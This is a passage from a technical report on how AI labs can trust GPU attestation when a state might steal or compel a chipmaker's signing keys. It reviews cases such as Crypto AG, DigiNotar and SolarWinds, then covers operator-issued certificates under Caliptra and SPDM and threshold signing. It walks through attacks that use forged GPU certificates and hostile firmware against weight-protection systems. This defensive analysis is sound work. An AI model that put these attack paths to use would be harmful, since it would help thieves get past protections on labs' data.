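| Case | What the attacker controlled | How long it stayed hidden | Who identified the attacker | Nearest equivalent at Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The design of cipher machines | From 1970 to 2020, despite suspicions | Journalists with the CIA's internal history | Chip design, or an ordinary firmware release |
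| Gemalto | Secret keys of SIM cards | From 2010 to 2015 | Journalists with leaked British and American documents | Copies of device identity keys |
| RSA | Secret seeds of login tokens | RSA noticed during the theft | The head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who blamed China | Vendor's copies of device identity keys, if any exist |
| DigiNotar | The power to issue web certificates | About a month from the company, over two from the public | No government, but most victims were in Iran | A provisioner CA |
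| Microsoft | A key that signs login tokens | At least a month of use | Microsoft and a US review board, which blamed a group tied to China | The NRAS token-signing key |
| Nvidia | Two certificates for signing Windows software | About a week, by the gang's account | The gang itself | The firmware-signing key, loosely |

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and arranged for many of the machines to use encryption that the two agencies could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Iran became suspicious and arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, holding him for nine months, but the company stayed in business. The *Washington Post*, with German and Swiss broadcasters, published the story in February 2020. A customer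 who examined one of these machines could have confirmed that it was a genuine Crypto AG product running exactly what Crypto AG intended. Attestation gives the same assurance about a GPU, so it offers little protection against a state that secretly controls the chipmaker.

Each SIM card holds a key that it shares with the phone network, and anyone with a copy can decrypt the phone's traffic. Documents from Edward Snowden, which *The Intercept* published in 2015, describe how Britain's GCHQ and the NSA sought these keys at Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. According to the documents, the agencies searched the emails of people at SIM makers and phone networks for files of keys being sent between them. Gemalto had noticed sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 without knowing who was behind them, and after investigating, it concluded that the two agencies had probably carried out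 an operation against it. But it denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale, saying they had reached only its office network. It also said it had never supplied the Somali operator from which they reportedly took 300,000 keys. The keys were exposed because they had to be sent between the SIM maker and the phone network. A GPU that generates its own private key avoids this, but Nvidia hasn't made clear whether its GPUs generate their own.

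RSA's customers logged in with small tokens that displayed a changing code calculated from a secret seed. RSA kept copies of the seeds. In March 2011 intruders broke in through an email attachment disguised as a recruitment plan and copied the seeds. Within about two months somebody used the stolen data in an attack on Lockheed Martin, the defence company, and RSA offered to replace tokens for customers around the world. Nvidia is exposed to the same kind of theft if it keeps copies of GPU identity keys, but not if it destroys them.

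The closest case to the false GPU is that of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011, intruders made its systems issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of perhaps 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The intruders apparently didn't extract the signing keys from the hardware that protected them, because they could submit signing requests instead. DigiNotar's records were so incomplete that it couldn't list all the false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting its root certificate, and the company was bankrupt within a month of the news.

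In 2023 attackers used a stolen Microsoft key much as an attacker could use a stolen NRAS key. They forged the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it, but a flaw in its software let the key work for business accounts too. The State Department noticed first, because it had paid for detailed logs and written its own rule to flag unusual access. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated, found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had got the key. A lab that keeps its own attestation records might detect a forged GPU token in a similar way, although such a token leaves less unusual behaviour to notice.

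Nvidia's own loss of keys is the least similar case, because those keys had no role in GPU attestation. In February 2022 Lapsus$, a gang that included teenagers, stole Nvidia employees' credentials and internal files. It leaked two certificates, along with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to make malware look legitimate. The theft shows that a gang with far fewer resources than a state could obtain some of Nvidia's signing keys, and that an expired key can still be useful to a thief.

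An attacker who can change what the company signs doesn't need its keys. According to the US government, Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into software that SolarWinds was building in 2020. SolarWinds signed the software and sent it out as a normal update. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the code went unnoticed for roughly nine months. A similar intrusion at a chipmaker could put hostile code into an ordinary firmware release.

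### Recent incidents at Nvidia and its suppliers

The most recent confirmed breach at Nvidia affected Brev, its platform for developing software on rented cloud machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, Nvidia told customers that it had found unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October 2026. The intruders may have obtained SSH keys that Brev had set up, which let their holder log in to a customer's machine remotely. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not disclose how the attackers got in or how far they went.

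None of these reports connects the Brev breach to device certificates, firmware signing or the attestation services. Those use different keys, which a careful company would keep well away from a developer platform. But someone with an SSH key can get around attestation if the key lets them log in to a confidential virtual machine that has already passed every check.

A factory mistake can also expose secrets without any attacker. In May 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in how it prepared the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24218* (2026), the factory cloned one software image onto multiple machines, so they shipped with identical SSH host keys, which a computer uses to prove its identity to someone logging in. Anyone who extracted the key from one machine could have impersonated the others. These were not attestation keys either, and copying a disk image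 is a cruder process than burning fuses. Still, the step was meant to give each machine its own identity, and nobody noticed that it had failed before the machines shipped.

Two extortion gangs have since claimed to hold Nvidia's data. The Gentlemen listed the company on 18 November without publishing any evidence. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) quotes a researcher who warned that the gang has exaggerated before and expected misattributed data or a small breach. On 3 December, INC Ransom claimed to have 650 gigabytes of data, including firmware and debugging material for server components, and posted 25 screenshots. *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has verified this claim and that Nvidia has found no indication that its internal systems were compromised.

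The evidence in both cases points towards suppliers. The samples from INC Ransom refer to Ingrasys, which builds servers. The Gentlemen had listed Jentech, a Taiwanese company in Nvidia's hardware programme, since 6 October, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (2026) adds that Nvidia was investigating a possible incident at an outside partner. Neither gang has claimed to have signing keys, but a state could use stolen design files to look for flaws or build a more convincing imitation GPU.

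A foreign state could also target a chipmaker's staff, including its most senior executives. In November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. President Trump said that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and his return posed no national security risk. The company's investigation continues with Huang's cooperation, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. These reports do not concern signing keys, and a chief executive is unlikely to handle them. An engineer who runs the signing service, or a technician at a provisioning site, would be more useful to a foreign agency and attract far less attention.

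### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature, but it published no technical evidence.

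Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later David Reber, its chief security officer, made the company's case in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A kill switch is a built-in way to disable a chip remotely. Reber argued that criminals and hostile states would eventually find any such mechanism, and that it would be a single point of failure in hospitals, power grids and everything else that runs on GPUs. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

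Nvidia's flat denial deserves some weight. A secrecy order can make a company stay silent, but it is much less clear that one can make it lie. However, the denial doesn't cover signed firmware. Nvidia can change what a GPU does without a backdoor, because the GPU accepts firmware that Nvidia has signed. Someone still has to load that firmware, so this isn't the remote control that Nvidia denied having. But Reber's argument about single points of failure applies fairly well to a key that can sign firmware for a whole generation of GPUs.

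Mere suspicion hurt Nvidia's sales of the H20. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales shrank to almost nothing within months, though national pride and a wish to support Chinese chipmakers surely played a part.

### Proposals to track chips

American law may yet require the tracking features that worried China. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the mechanism needn't be a tracker. Commerce would choose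 among these measures. The strictest option would have the GPU answer signals, and its answers would reveal roughly where it is.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether this can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

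As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these measures. They would most likely pass as part of the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), a lobbyist who heads an AI security advocacy group puts the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass at up to 65%.

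The chip would have to sign its location signals, since otherwise a smuggler could send them from an ordinary computer instead. A smuggler who had a copy of the chip's key could forge the signature and run that computer in Singapore while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. A tracking law that relied on such signals would make the US government a kind of relying party and give China one more reason to want Nvidia's keys.

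### Whether a state would bother

A state has easier ways to steal a model than gaining control of a chipmaker's keys. RAND's study of weight theft lists 38 of them, including bribing employees, exploiting unknown software flaws and walking into the building. The false-GPU attack also needs an accomplice in the data centre, who could more easily attack the processor, as in TEE.fail. A competent agency that wanted to steal just one model once would almost certainly not try to get Nvidia's keys.

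A chipmaker's key becomes more attractive if the state wants access repeatedly. A bribed technician gives access to one site until they back out or lose their job, whereas a CA key or a firmware-signing key works at every site that uses the affected chips, including data centres not yet built. Crypto AG repaid its purchase price many times over because it kept selling to new governments. A state might also prefer a key because it can use one without approaching anybody at the target.

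The other attraction of stealing the keys is deniability. If a lab found a false GPU certificate with a valid Nvidia signature, it would first suspect Nvidia or the US government, which might suit a thief in Beijing or Moscow. States have used chip companies' keys in this way before. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, included drivers signed with keys from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. News reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted it. The signatures helped the program get past Windows' defences, but they also gave investigators concrete evidence, and the companies' certificates soon became useless. A forged GPU certificate would carry the same risk if a customer had kept a copy.

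The risk that discovery would ruin the vendor is not enough to deter every state from gaining control of its keys. Discovery ruined DigiNotar, but RSA, Gemalto and Microsoft survived, and Nvidia's customers would find it even harder to leave because there are few comparable GPUs. The prospect of damage should restrain the United States, which has the most to lose from a collapse of trust in Nvidia and has already seen an unproven accusation hurt the company's sales in China. A rival state's only reason for restraint would be to keep a useful key secret.

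How much this matters to a lab depends partly on where the lab is. The US government can serve an order on an American lab directly, so that lab should worry mainly about a foreign agency that has broken into Nvidia or recruited someone there. A European or Gulf lab has to consider that possibility too, along with an American order to Nvidia that the lab would never hear about. An ordinary company that wants to keep its cloud provider from reading its customer records doesn't need to worry about either.

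The risk to a leading AI lab is probably small in any one year, but it is likely to grow as the lab closes easier routes of attack by vetting its staff, cutting its network off from the outside and guarding its servers against tampering. The attacker then has fewer options, and one of them is the chipmaker's keys, which the lab can't secure by itself.

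## Certificates issued by the operator instead of the chipmaker

A stolen Nvidia CA key is dangerous because verifiers keep trusting that CA for as long as the GPUs are in use. They could instead trust it only once, when the GPUs arrive. Whoever takes delivery would then issue their own certificate for a key inside each device, and from then on verifiers would check the certificate chain against that party's root key instead of Nvidia's.

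The Open Compute Project, an open hardware group, is drafting a specification for operator-issued certificates. The issuer still has to trust the vendor's certificate during enrolment, but the draft describes this trust as "point-in-time". If somebody later steals the vendor's CA key, verifiers can keep relying on devices already enrolled.

Large operators also want to issue their own certificates because doing so simplifies verification. Their servers contain parts from many vendors, each with its own root key, and an operator with one root of its own can check them all in the same way. Few operators would build the system just to guard against a state.

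### Enrolling a device

Devices that use the SPDM authentication protocol keep their certificate chains in numbered slots. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, follows the Open Compute Project's draft for these slots. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* assigns slot 0 to the vendor's chain, which nobody can change, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant, and leaves slot 1 spare.

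1. Staff inspect the delivery. They count the devices, compare serial numbers with the order and look for signs of tampering.
2. An enrolment server attests each device in the ordinary way, using the vendor's chain in slot 0 and the vendor's revocation service.
3. The server finds out which keys the device has and which slot is the owner's. It picks a key and asks for a certificate request for it, sending a fresh 32-byte nonce.
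4. The device returns the request in a signed envelope that also contains the nonce.
5. The server checks the nonce and the signature. If both are right, the owner's CA signs a certificate.
6. The server writes the certificate to slot 2, reads it back and runs a trial attestation with it.

In later attestations, the verifier requests slot 2 and checks the response against the owner's root. The first step is mostly common sense, since the draft allows owners to use evidence other than the vendor's certificates but includes little else about physical inspection.

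The envelope in step 4 fixes a weakness in SPDM's existing certificate request. A device signs that request only with the key it wants certified. This shows that the sender has the private key, but the sender could be a laptop that generated the key a moment ago. In the draft, the device also signs with its attestation key *a*, which the server can already trace to the vendor:

Sign(*a*, *n* ‖ *r* ‖ *t*)

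Here *n* is the nonce, *r* is the certificate request and *t* lists the kinds of input that went into the new key, such as owner entropy or particular firmware. The owner can use *t* to tell what kind of key it is certifying.

Slots also need protection from unauthorized writes. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra, warns that an attacker could otherwise install a false certificate, block the rightful owner's slot, or wear out the device's flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra therefore requires a credential for each slot, limits how often anyone can change certificates, and keeps a log.

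### Two identities in one chip

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, and its circuit design and firmware are open source. According to version 2.0 of the main specification, from CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and creates its chain of identities in under 200 milliseconds, so neither its size nor its speed is a great obstacle to putting it in a GPU.

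Caliptra gives each chip two long-term identities. The first depends only on a secret *u* that the factory puts in the fuses. The second also depends on owner entropy *e*, random bits that the owner burns in on arrival. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification gives the exact derivation. For the factory identity, the chip computes

*c*₁ = KDF(*u*, "idevid_cdi")

(*d*₁, *D*₁) = KeyGen(KDF(*c*₁, "idevid_ecc_key"))

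The words in quotation marks are fixed labels that keep keys for different purposes apart. For the owner identity, the chip adds *e* using HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as its first input:

*c*₂ = HMAC(HMAC(*c*₁, "ldevid_cdi"), *e*)

(*d*₂, *D*₂) = KeyGen(KDF(*c*₂, "ldevid_ecc_key"))

The chip signs a certificate for *D*₂ with *d*₁, then erases its working copy of *d*₁ before it loads any firmware that can change. Someone who copied *u* in the factory can calculate *d*₁ but not *d*₂, because they don't have *e*. If the owner certifies *D*₂, the stolen factory secret is no longer enough to impersonate the device.

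The vendor's chip helps generate *e*. It should mix the owner's value with output from its own random number generator, so that someone who saw the owner's value still couldn't work out *e*. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to supply their value in a "clean room environment". If the owner doesn't supply one, *e* is a constant that anyone can guess, and the second identity is no better than the first.

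The fuses hold up to 32 bytes of owner entropy in four 8-byte slots, and each slot can be filled only once. One slot adds only 64 bits of randomness. A state that already had *u* might conceivably search 2^64 possibilities for a valuable target, so an owner facing such an attacker should fill at least two slots. But filling all four leaves none for the next owner or for a fresh start after an incident.

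CHIPS Alliance says this stops attackers who obtained *u* before the chip reached its owner, provided they can't fully impersonate the chip during enrolment or read *e* afterwards. If enrolment happens over a network, an attacker with *u* could impersonate the chip by intercepting the exchange and registering an owner identity of their own, with a valid signature from *d*₁. The owner therefore needs further evidence that the answer came from the chip, such as a direct cable to the machine in front of them.

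Repairs can break the third condition. If a chip goes back to the vendor with its fuses already set, someone there could extract both *u* and *e*. An owner that gets the same chip back should treat it as a new delivery, though it would be better to ask for a different chip.

### Compromise before and after enrolment

Suppose the lab in the running example arranges with the data centre to enrol its 10,000 GPUs itself, and the GPUs support everything described so far, which Nvidia's may not. The lab's staff supervise the work, which proceeds at 50 servers a day and so lasts from 1 to 25 March.

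In one scenario, a state steals Nvidia's provisioner key on 1 June. Its accomplice in the data centre connects eight fake GPUs with valid Nvidia certificates to a server. But the lab's key server requires certificates issued by the lab. The fake GPUs could present copies of those, since certificates aren't secret, but they can't sign with the matching private keys, so the attack fails even though nobody at Nvidia or the lab knows about the theft.

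In August Nvidia discovers the theft and revokes the provisioner's certificate. Genuine GPUs under that CA start to fail attestation at other customers' sites, but the lab's GPUs still pass because its verifier no longer checks Nvidia's certificate chain.

The lab gets this benefit only if it stops accepting slot 0. A key server that fell back on Nvidia's chain whenever slot 3 was empty would let the false devices in. The lab would also have been at risk if 80 GPUs had broken down in July, before Nvidia discovered the theft, because it would have enrolled their replacements by checking certificates that the thief could forge.

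In the other version, the state steals the key on 1 February, a month before enrolment starts. On 10 March the accomplice gets eight false GPUs enrolled in place of real ones. They pass the check against Nvidia's chain and sign the lab's nonce, so the lab's CA gives them certificates. When Nvidia revokes its provisioner in August, the false devices continue to pass because they now hold the lab's own certificates. The lab would have been better off relying on Nvidia's chain, because it would at least have started rejecting them in August.

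To be able to recover from a compromise, the lab should keep the vendor certificates it saw at enrolment, along with serial numbers and the names of the staff present. It could then identify the GPUs it had enrolled under the compromised CA, though if one provisioner certified all 10,000, it would have to inspect them all. A count may also reveal the fraud. Eight extra devices would bring the number of certificates to 10,008, and eight substituted ones would leave eight real GPUs without certificates.

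The date of the theft matters less than whether the attacker can interfere with enrolment. A thief who steals the provisioner key in February but can't get a false device past the lab's staff during enrolment in March is no better off than one who steals it in June.

| What the attacker has | If they can interfere with enrolment | If they can act only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CA key | The lab certifies a false GPU | No use until replacements arrive |
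| A copy of one GPU's factory secret | The lab certifies a key that the attacker holds | No use if the certified key depends on owner entropy |
| Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Hostile firmware can run on real GPUs | The same, unless the chip also requires the owner's signature |
| The lab's CA key | Any false GPU passes | Any false GPU passes |

This protects considerably better against a state that can give Nvidia orders. An order to certify a false GPU would work in any year with Nvidia's chain. With the lab's chain, the state would have to act during those 25 days or wait for a delivery, and get past people watching for such an attempt.

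### Requiring the owner's signature on firmware

A certificate for the right GPU doesn't protect the weights if the GPU is running hostile firmware. Caliptra deals with part of this by requiring two signatures on its own firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner. The chip checks the vendor's signature against a key hash in its fuses, in the way described earlier. It then makes the same check on the owner's signature *s*ₒ:

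Hash(*K*ₒ) = *H*ₒ and Verify(*K*ₒ, *F*, *s*ₒ) = yes

Here *K*ₒ is the owner's public key and *F* is the firmware. The owner can burn the hash *H*ₒ into a fuse after delivery. If the owner leaves that fuse blank, the chip accepts any owner key that comes with the firmware, so anyone can supply a valid second signature. The chip puts the hash of the owner key in one of its certificates, where a relying party can check it.

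If the owner has set the fuse, a thief with only the vendor's signing key can't start a special build on one server. The owner can also wait a few weeks to adopt a new release while others examine it. But the owner will usually sign whatever the vendor supplies, because it can't find a well-hidden backdoor in a large binary. Hostile code in an ordinary release would therefore get both signatures.

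How much of a GPU this would protect depends on how the chipmaker integrates Caliptra. In passive mode, Caliptra checks the signatures on its own firmware but only records measurements of the chip's other firmware. In subsystem mode, introduced with version 2.0, it also authorises that other firmware. A buyer should ask which mode a product uses and whether the owner's signature covers the firmware that isolates the GPU's memory.

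Caliptra also makes it easier to recover from the loss of a signing key. The chip supports up to four of the vendor's ECDSA keys and has fuses to revoke them one at a time. Version 2.0 can require a second, quantum-resistant signature on firmware, and creates each identity in both an ECDSA and a quantum-resistant form.

These measures don't protect against flawed silicon. The chipmaker supplies the circuits that derive the keys and check both signatures, and a hidden function would work just as well in a chip with the owner's certificate. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. Outsiders can study the design because the code is open source, but somebody still has to check that the finished silicon matches it.

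### What Nvidia's hardware allows

Nvidia supports customer certificates on several of its networking products. According to Nvidia, the ConnectX-9 network card keeps Nvidia's certificate chain in slot 0 and lets customers put their own chains in other slots. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same arrangement for BlueField-3, and Nvidia's pages on the older ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-7 describe it for those cards.

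These cards probably can't follow the whole procedure in the draft. Nvidia says they use SPDM 1.1, but Caliptra's guide requires version 1.3 or later because the vendor, owner and tenant may each certify a different key. An Nvidia customer may therefore have to certify a key that the vendor's chain already covers, and use Nvidia's method to install the certificate.

The external root-of-trust chips on some of Nvidia's boards are more restrictive: in March 2026, Nvidia still supported only its own certificates on them.

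The documents suggest that Nvidia's GPUs don't support operator-issued certificates, but they don't settle the matter. Nvidia's list of devices with this kind of attestation contains a switch chip, network cards and BlueField-3, but no GPU. The certificate chain that Gu and colleagues retrieved from an H100 led only to Nvidia. According to a user's post in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, when a Hopper GPU attests, the driver asks the GPU's control processor for signed measurements through an SPDM software library. SPDM allows for several certificate slots, so the protocol poses no obvious obstacle. But the GPU's firmware would have to accept a customer's chain, and the driver and verifier would have to request it. A buyer should assume that Nvidia's GPUs don't offer this until Nvidia confirms in writing that they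 do.

The lab can still get much of the benefit from existing GPUs without Nvidia's help, because a certificate doesn't have to be stored inside the device it describes. When a GPU arrives, the lab can attest it under supervision, take the public identity key from Nvidia's certificate and sign its own certificate for that key. It keeps this certificate on the key server. At each later attestation, the lab's verifier checks that the GPU's certificate chain passes through a key the lab has certified.

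Operator-issued certificates, like the list of public keys described earlier, would stop false GPUs but not a thief with a copy of a real GPU's identity key. Stopping the thief would require something like owner entropy, and the published accounts of the H100 describe no such feature. The lab would still depend on Nvidia for the firmware and the reference values.

Caliptra would add these features, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any GPU on the market contains it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* presentation lists GPUs among the intended devices. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD has committed to using it in its server products. AMD's MI455X GPU has "a silicon root of trust" and supports SPDM, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*. That root of trust might be Caliptra, but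 the phrase is generic.

Nvidia is one of the four founders, who decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. This gives Nvidia a say in the design but doesn't oblige it to use the result in its own GPUs.

### The cloud or the tenant as issuer

An operator certificate protects the lab only if the lab has reason to trust the issuer. If the data centre issues the certificates, its CA could certify a false GPU, as Nvidia's could. The accomplice might not need to steal the CA key. An administrator with access to the enrolment server could submit false requests, as the intruders did at DigiNotar. A data-centre company is also unlikely to guard a CA better than Nvidia does. This arrangement makes sense for a company that owns and runs its own machines, but the lab in the example would be relying on the people it wants to keep out.

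The lab should therefore be the issuer, using the slot for tenants. The data centre can still keep its own certificates for managing its fleet, because the draft allows a device to hold certificates from several issuers at once and each verifier requests the one it needs.

Tenants usually arrive after the hardware is in service. CHIPS Alliance expects them to install their certificates in a working cloud data centre, over networks they have no reason to trust. They can't inspect the hardware on delivery or connect to it by cable, so they have to rely on the vendor's certificate chain and the data centre's assurances. An attacker with a copy of the factory secret could intercept the enrolment. Tenants also depend on the entropy the owner burned in, because there are too few slots to give every customer a fresh value.

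For a short lease, the tenant's own certificate is almost useless. A customer who enrols a GPU and sends it a secret five minutes later has trusted the vendor at nearly the same time as sending the secret. A lab that leases 10,000 GPUs for three years has much more to gain from its own certificates, and enough bargaining power to demand that its staff attend the delivery.

A tenant can also choose a key that limits what the data centre can change. Below the owner identity, Caliptra derives further keys from firmware measurements and from settings such as the owner's signing key. If the tenant certifies one of these keys, the certificate stops working as soon as the data centre changes any of those inputs. Even a legitimate firmware update would invalidate the certificate, and the lab would then have to enrol all 10,000 GPUs again. Certifying the owner identity avoids this, and the lab can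 check the firmware through the measurements instead.

Whoever issues the certificates must protect the new CA's key. Someone who stole it could do everything that a thief with Nvidia's provisioner key could do, but only against parties that trust this CA. The lab's key is easier to protect than Nvidia's, because the lab uses it for 25 days and can then lock it in a safe until replacements arrive. The lab could also divide the key among several holders.

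A lab with a single key server could use a plain list of public keys instead of a CA. A list of 10,000 keys at 96 bytes each would take up about a megabyte. An attacker would have no signing key to steal, but could still add a false GPU if they were able to edit the list. A CA makes more sense for an operator with verifiers at many sites.

### Unfinished parts of the draft

The Open Compute Project's draft has only placeholders for the sections on discovering a device's keys and on confidential computing. Its sections on storing a certificate and requesting it later name the SPDM mechanism but leave the details for another version. Revocation is outside the draft's scope, so an issuer has to build its own way to withdraw certificates. For Caliptra's owner identities, CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping a list of the certificates that are still acceptable.

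Caliptra's guide already sets out key discovery, slot numbers and the credentials for writing to a slot. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a version of the specification that includes key discovery. The new commands are still vendor-defined extensions to SPDM, and the Open Compute Project hopes version 1.5 of the standard will include them. Until it does, a buyer can't assume that two vendors' devices will enrol in the same way.

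The missing section on confidential computing is the most important one for GPUs. It would need to specify whether the host or the confidential virtual machine may write to a tenant's slot, since the host may belong to the attacker. Verifiers that give a single result for a processor and its GPUs together would also need a way to record whose root certificate they used for each.

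## Requiring several independent parties to sign or verify

Operator certificates move the power to admit a GPU from one organisation to another, but one stolen CA key can still let in a fake device. A lab that wants to rely less on any one party can use arrangements that require an attacker to corrupt several at once. The four main arrangements work against different attacks.

| Design | Attack it makes harder | Attack that still works |
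|---|---|---|
| Evidence from several vendors' roots | Forged evidence about the processor or the host | A false GPU, if only Nvidia certifies GPUs |
| A CA or firmware key split among several holders | Theft of the key, or an order to one holder | A bad request that the holders approve without checking |
| Several verifiers for the same evidence | A false pass from one verifier | False certificates and reference values, which mislead them all |
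| A public append-only log | A certificate, firmware release or reference file made for one victim | Hostile code that everybody gets and nobody notices |

None of the four would expose a hidden function in the GPU's circuits.

### Evidence from several vendors

The lab in the running example could require an attestation from a TPM in each server, in addition to those from the processor and the GPU, and release the weights key only if all three pass.

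The attraction is easy to see with some illustrative numbers. Suppose a hostile state has a 0.05 chance of controlling any one vendor's root. If the chances are independent, it controls two particular roots with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one in 400. Now add a 0.02 chance of a shared cause that gives the state both roots together, such as one government with power over both companies. The probability becomes

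0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022

The shared cause now accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk, and adding more vendors exposed to it can't bring the total below 0.02. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all have their headquarters in the United States, so 0.02 is the relevant figure for a European lab that worries about a secret American order.

Multiplying the probabilities is also wrong when the attacker needs only one of the roots, which is often the case. In the false-GPU attack, the processor is genuine and its attestation is true. Intel's signature covers the processor and the confidential virtual machine, but it does not show whether the device at the other end of the PCIe link is a real GPU. If a state has a 0.05 chance of getting Nvidia's provisioner key, the chance that this attack gets past attestation stays at 0.05 however many processor and TPM reports the lab demands.

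Joint evidence helps when the attacker has forged the processor's half, as in TEE.fail, because an attacker who extracts an Intel key from a server at home can't use it to forge a signature from a TPM in the lab's data centre. The lab also has to know that the reports describe the same machine, and Kostal and colleagues drafted a joint format to record this.

CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, has published a design that adds a root of trust from outside the processor industry. A third-party CA, which could be the customer's own, certifies a key inside the server's physical TPM. Each new confidential virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, whose key certificate chains back through the physical TPM to the same CA. The virtual TPM measures the machine as it boots, and the verifier checks the virtual TPM's report alongside the processor's. A first version is in production on processors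 from the Chinese company Hygon, and developers are extending it to AMD and Intel.

But the virtual TPM runs inside memory that the processor protects. An attacker who can break that protection could corrupt the virtual TPM too, so the two roots are less independent than the multiplication requires. The design also does not include GPU evidence.

Apple has a stricter rule for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles its AI requests when a phone can't. Any component that an attacker could exploit to extract user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for its software attestation, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended PCC in June 2026 from its own servers to Google's, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan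 security chip.

This rule is better than asking for three reports in general because it applies to each component. How much it helps with a GPU depends on what the other root can observe. Google Cloud says Titan protects the boot process and the hardware platform. To catch a fake GPU, Titan or something else would have to confirm the GPU's identity independently of Nvidia.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its PCC fleet, Help Net Security reports. The ledger may be the more useful defence here if it records the GPUs' public keys and not just their serial numbers.

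### Splitting a signing key

Adding vendors doesn't help when the attacker needs only one key, but splitting that key among several people or companies can make it harder to misuse. In a threshold scheme, *n* holders each have a share of the key, and any *t* of them can sign together.

The H100's firmware loader carries an RSA signature, which makes a good example. To sign a number *h* derived from the firmware's hash, the signer calculates *h*ᵏ modulo a public number *N*, where *k* is the private key. Suppose three holders have shares that add up to the key, so that *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃. Then

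*h*ᵏ = *h*^*k*₁ · *h*^*k*₂ · *h*^*k*₃ (mod *N*)

Each holder calculates one factor, and anyone can multiply the factors. The result is an ordinary signature, and *k* never exists in one place.

This version needs all three holders. To let any three of five sign, designers build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key becomes the starting point of a random curve, calculated modulo a large prime:

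*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²

Holder number *i* gets the value *f*(*i*). Three points determine the curve and therefore *k*, while two points are compatible with every possible *k*. Threshold signature schemes let the holders use their points to sign without rebuilding the curve. Such schemes also exist for ECDSA, which Nvidia uses for its device certificates, but they are more complicated.

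Choosing *t* is a compromise. Suppose each of five holders fails independently with probability 0.1. Three or more fail with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This is the probability of a forgery if failure means that an attacker has a holder's share, or the probability that the group cannot sign if failure means that a holder is absent. With five holders, the two probabilities are equal only when three must sign.

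| Holders needed, out of five | Chance of forgery | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
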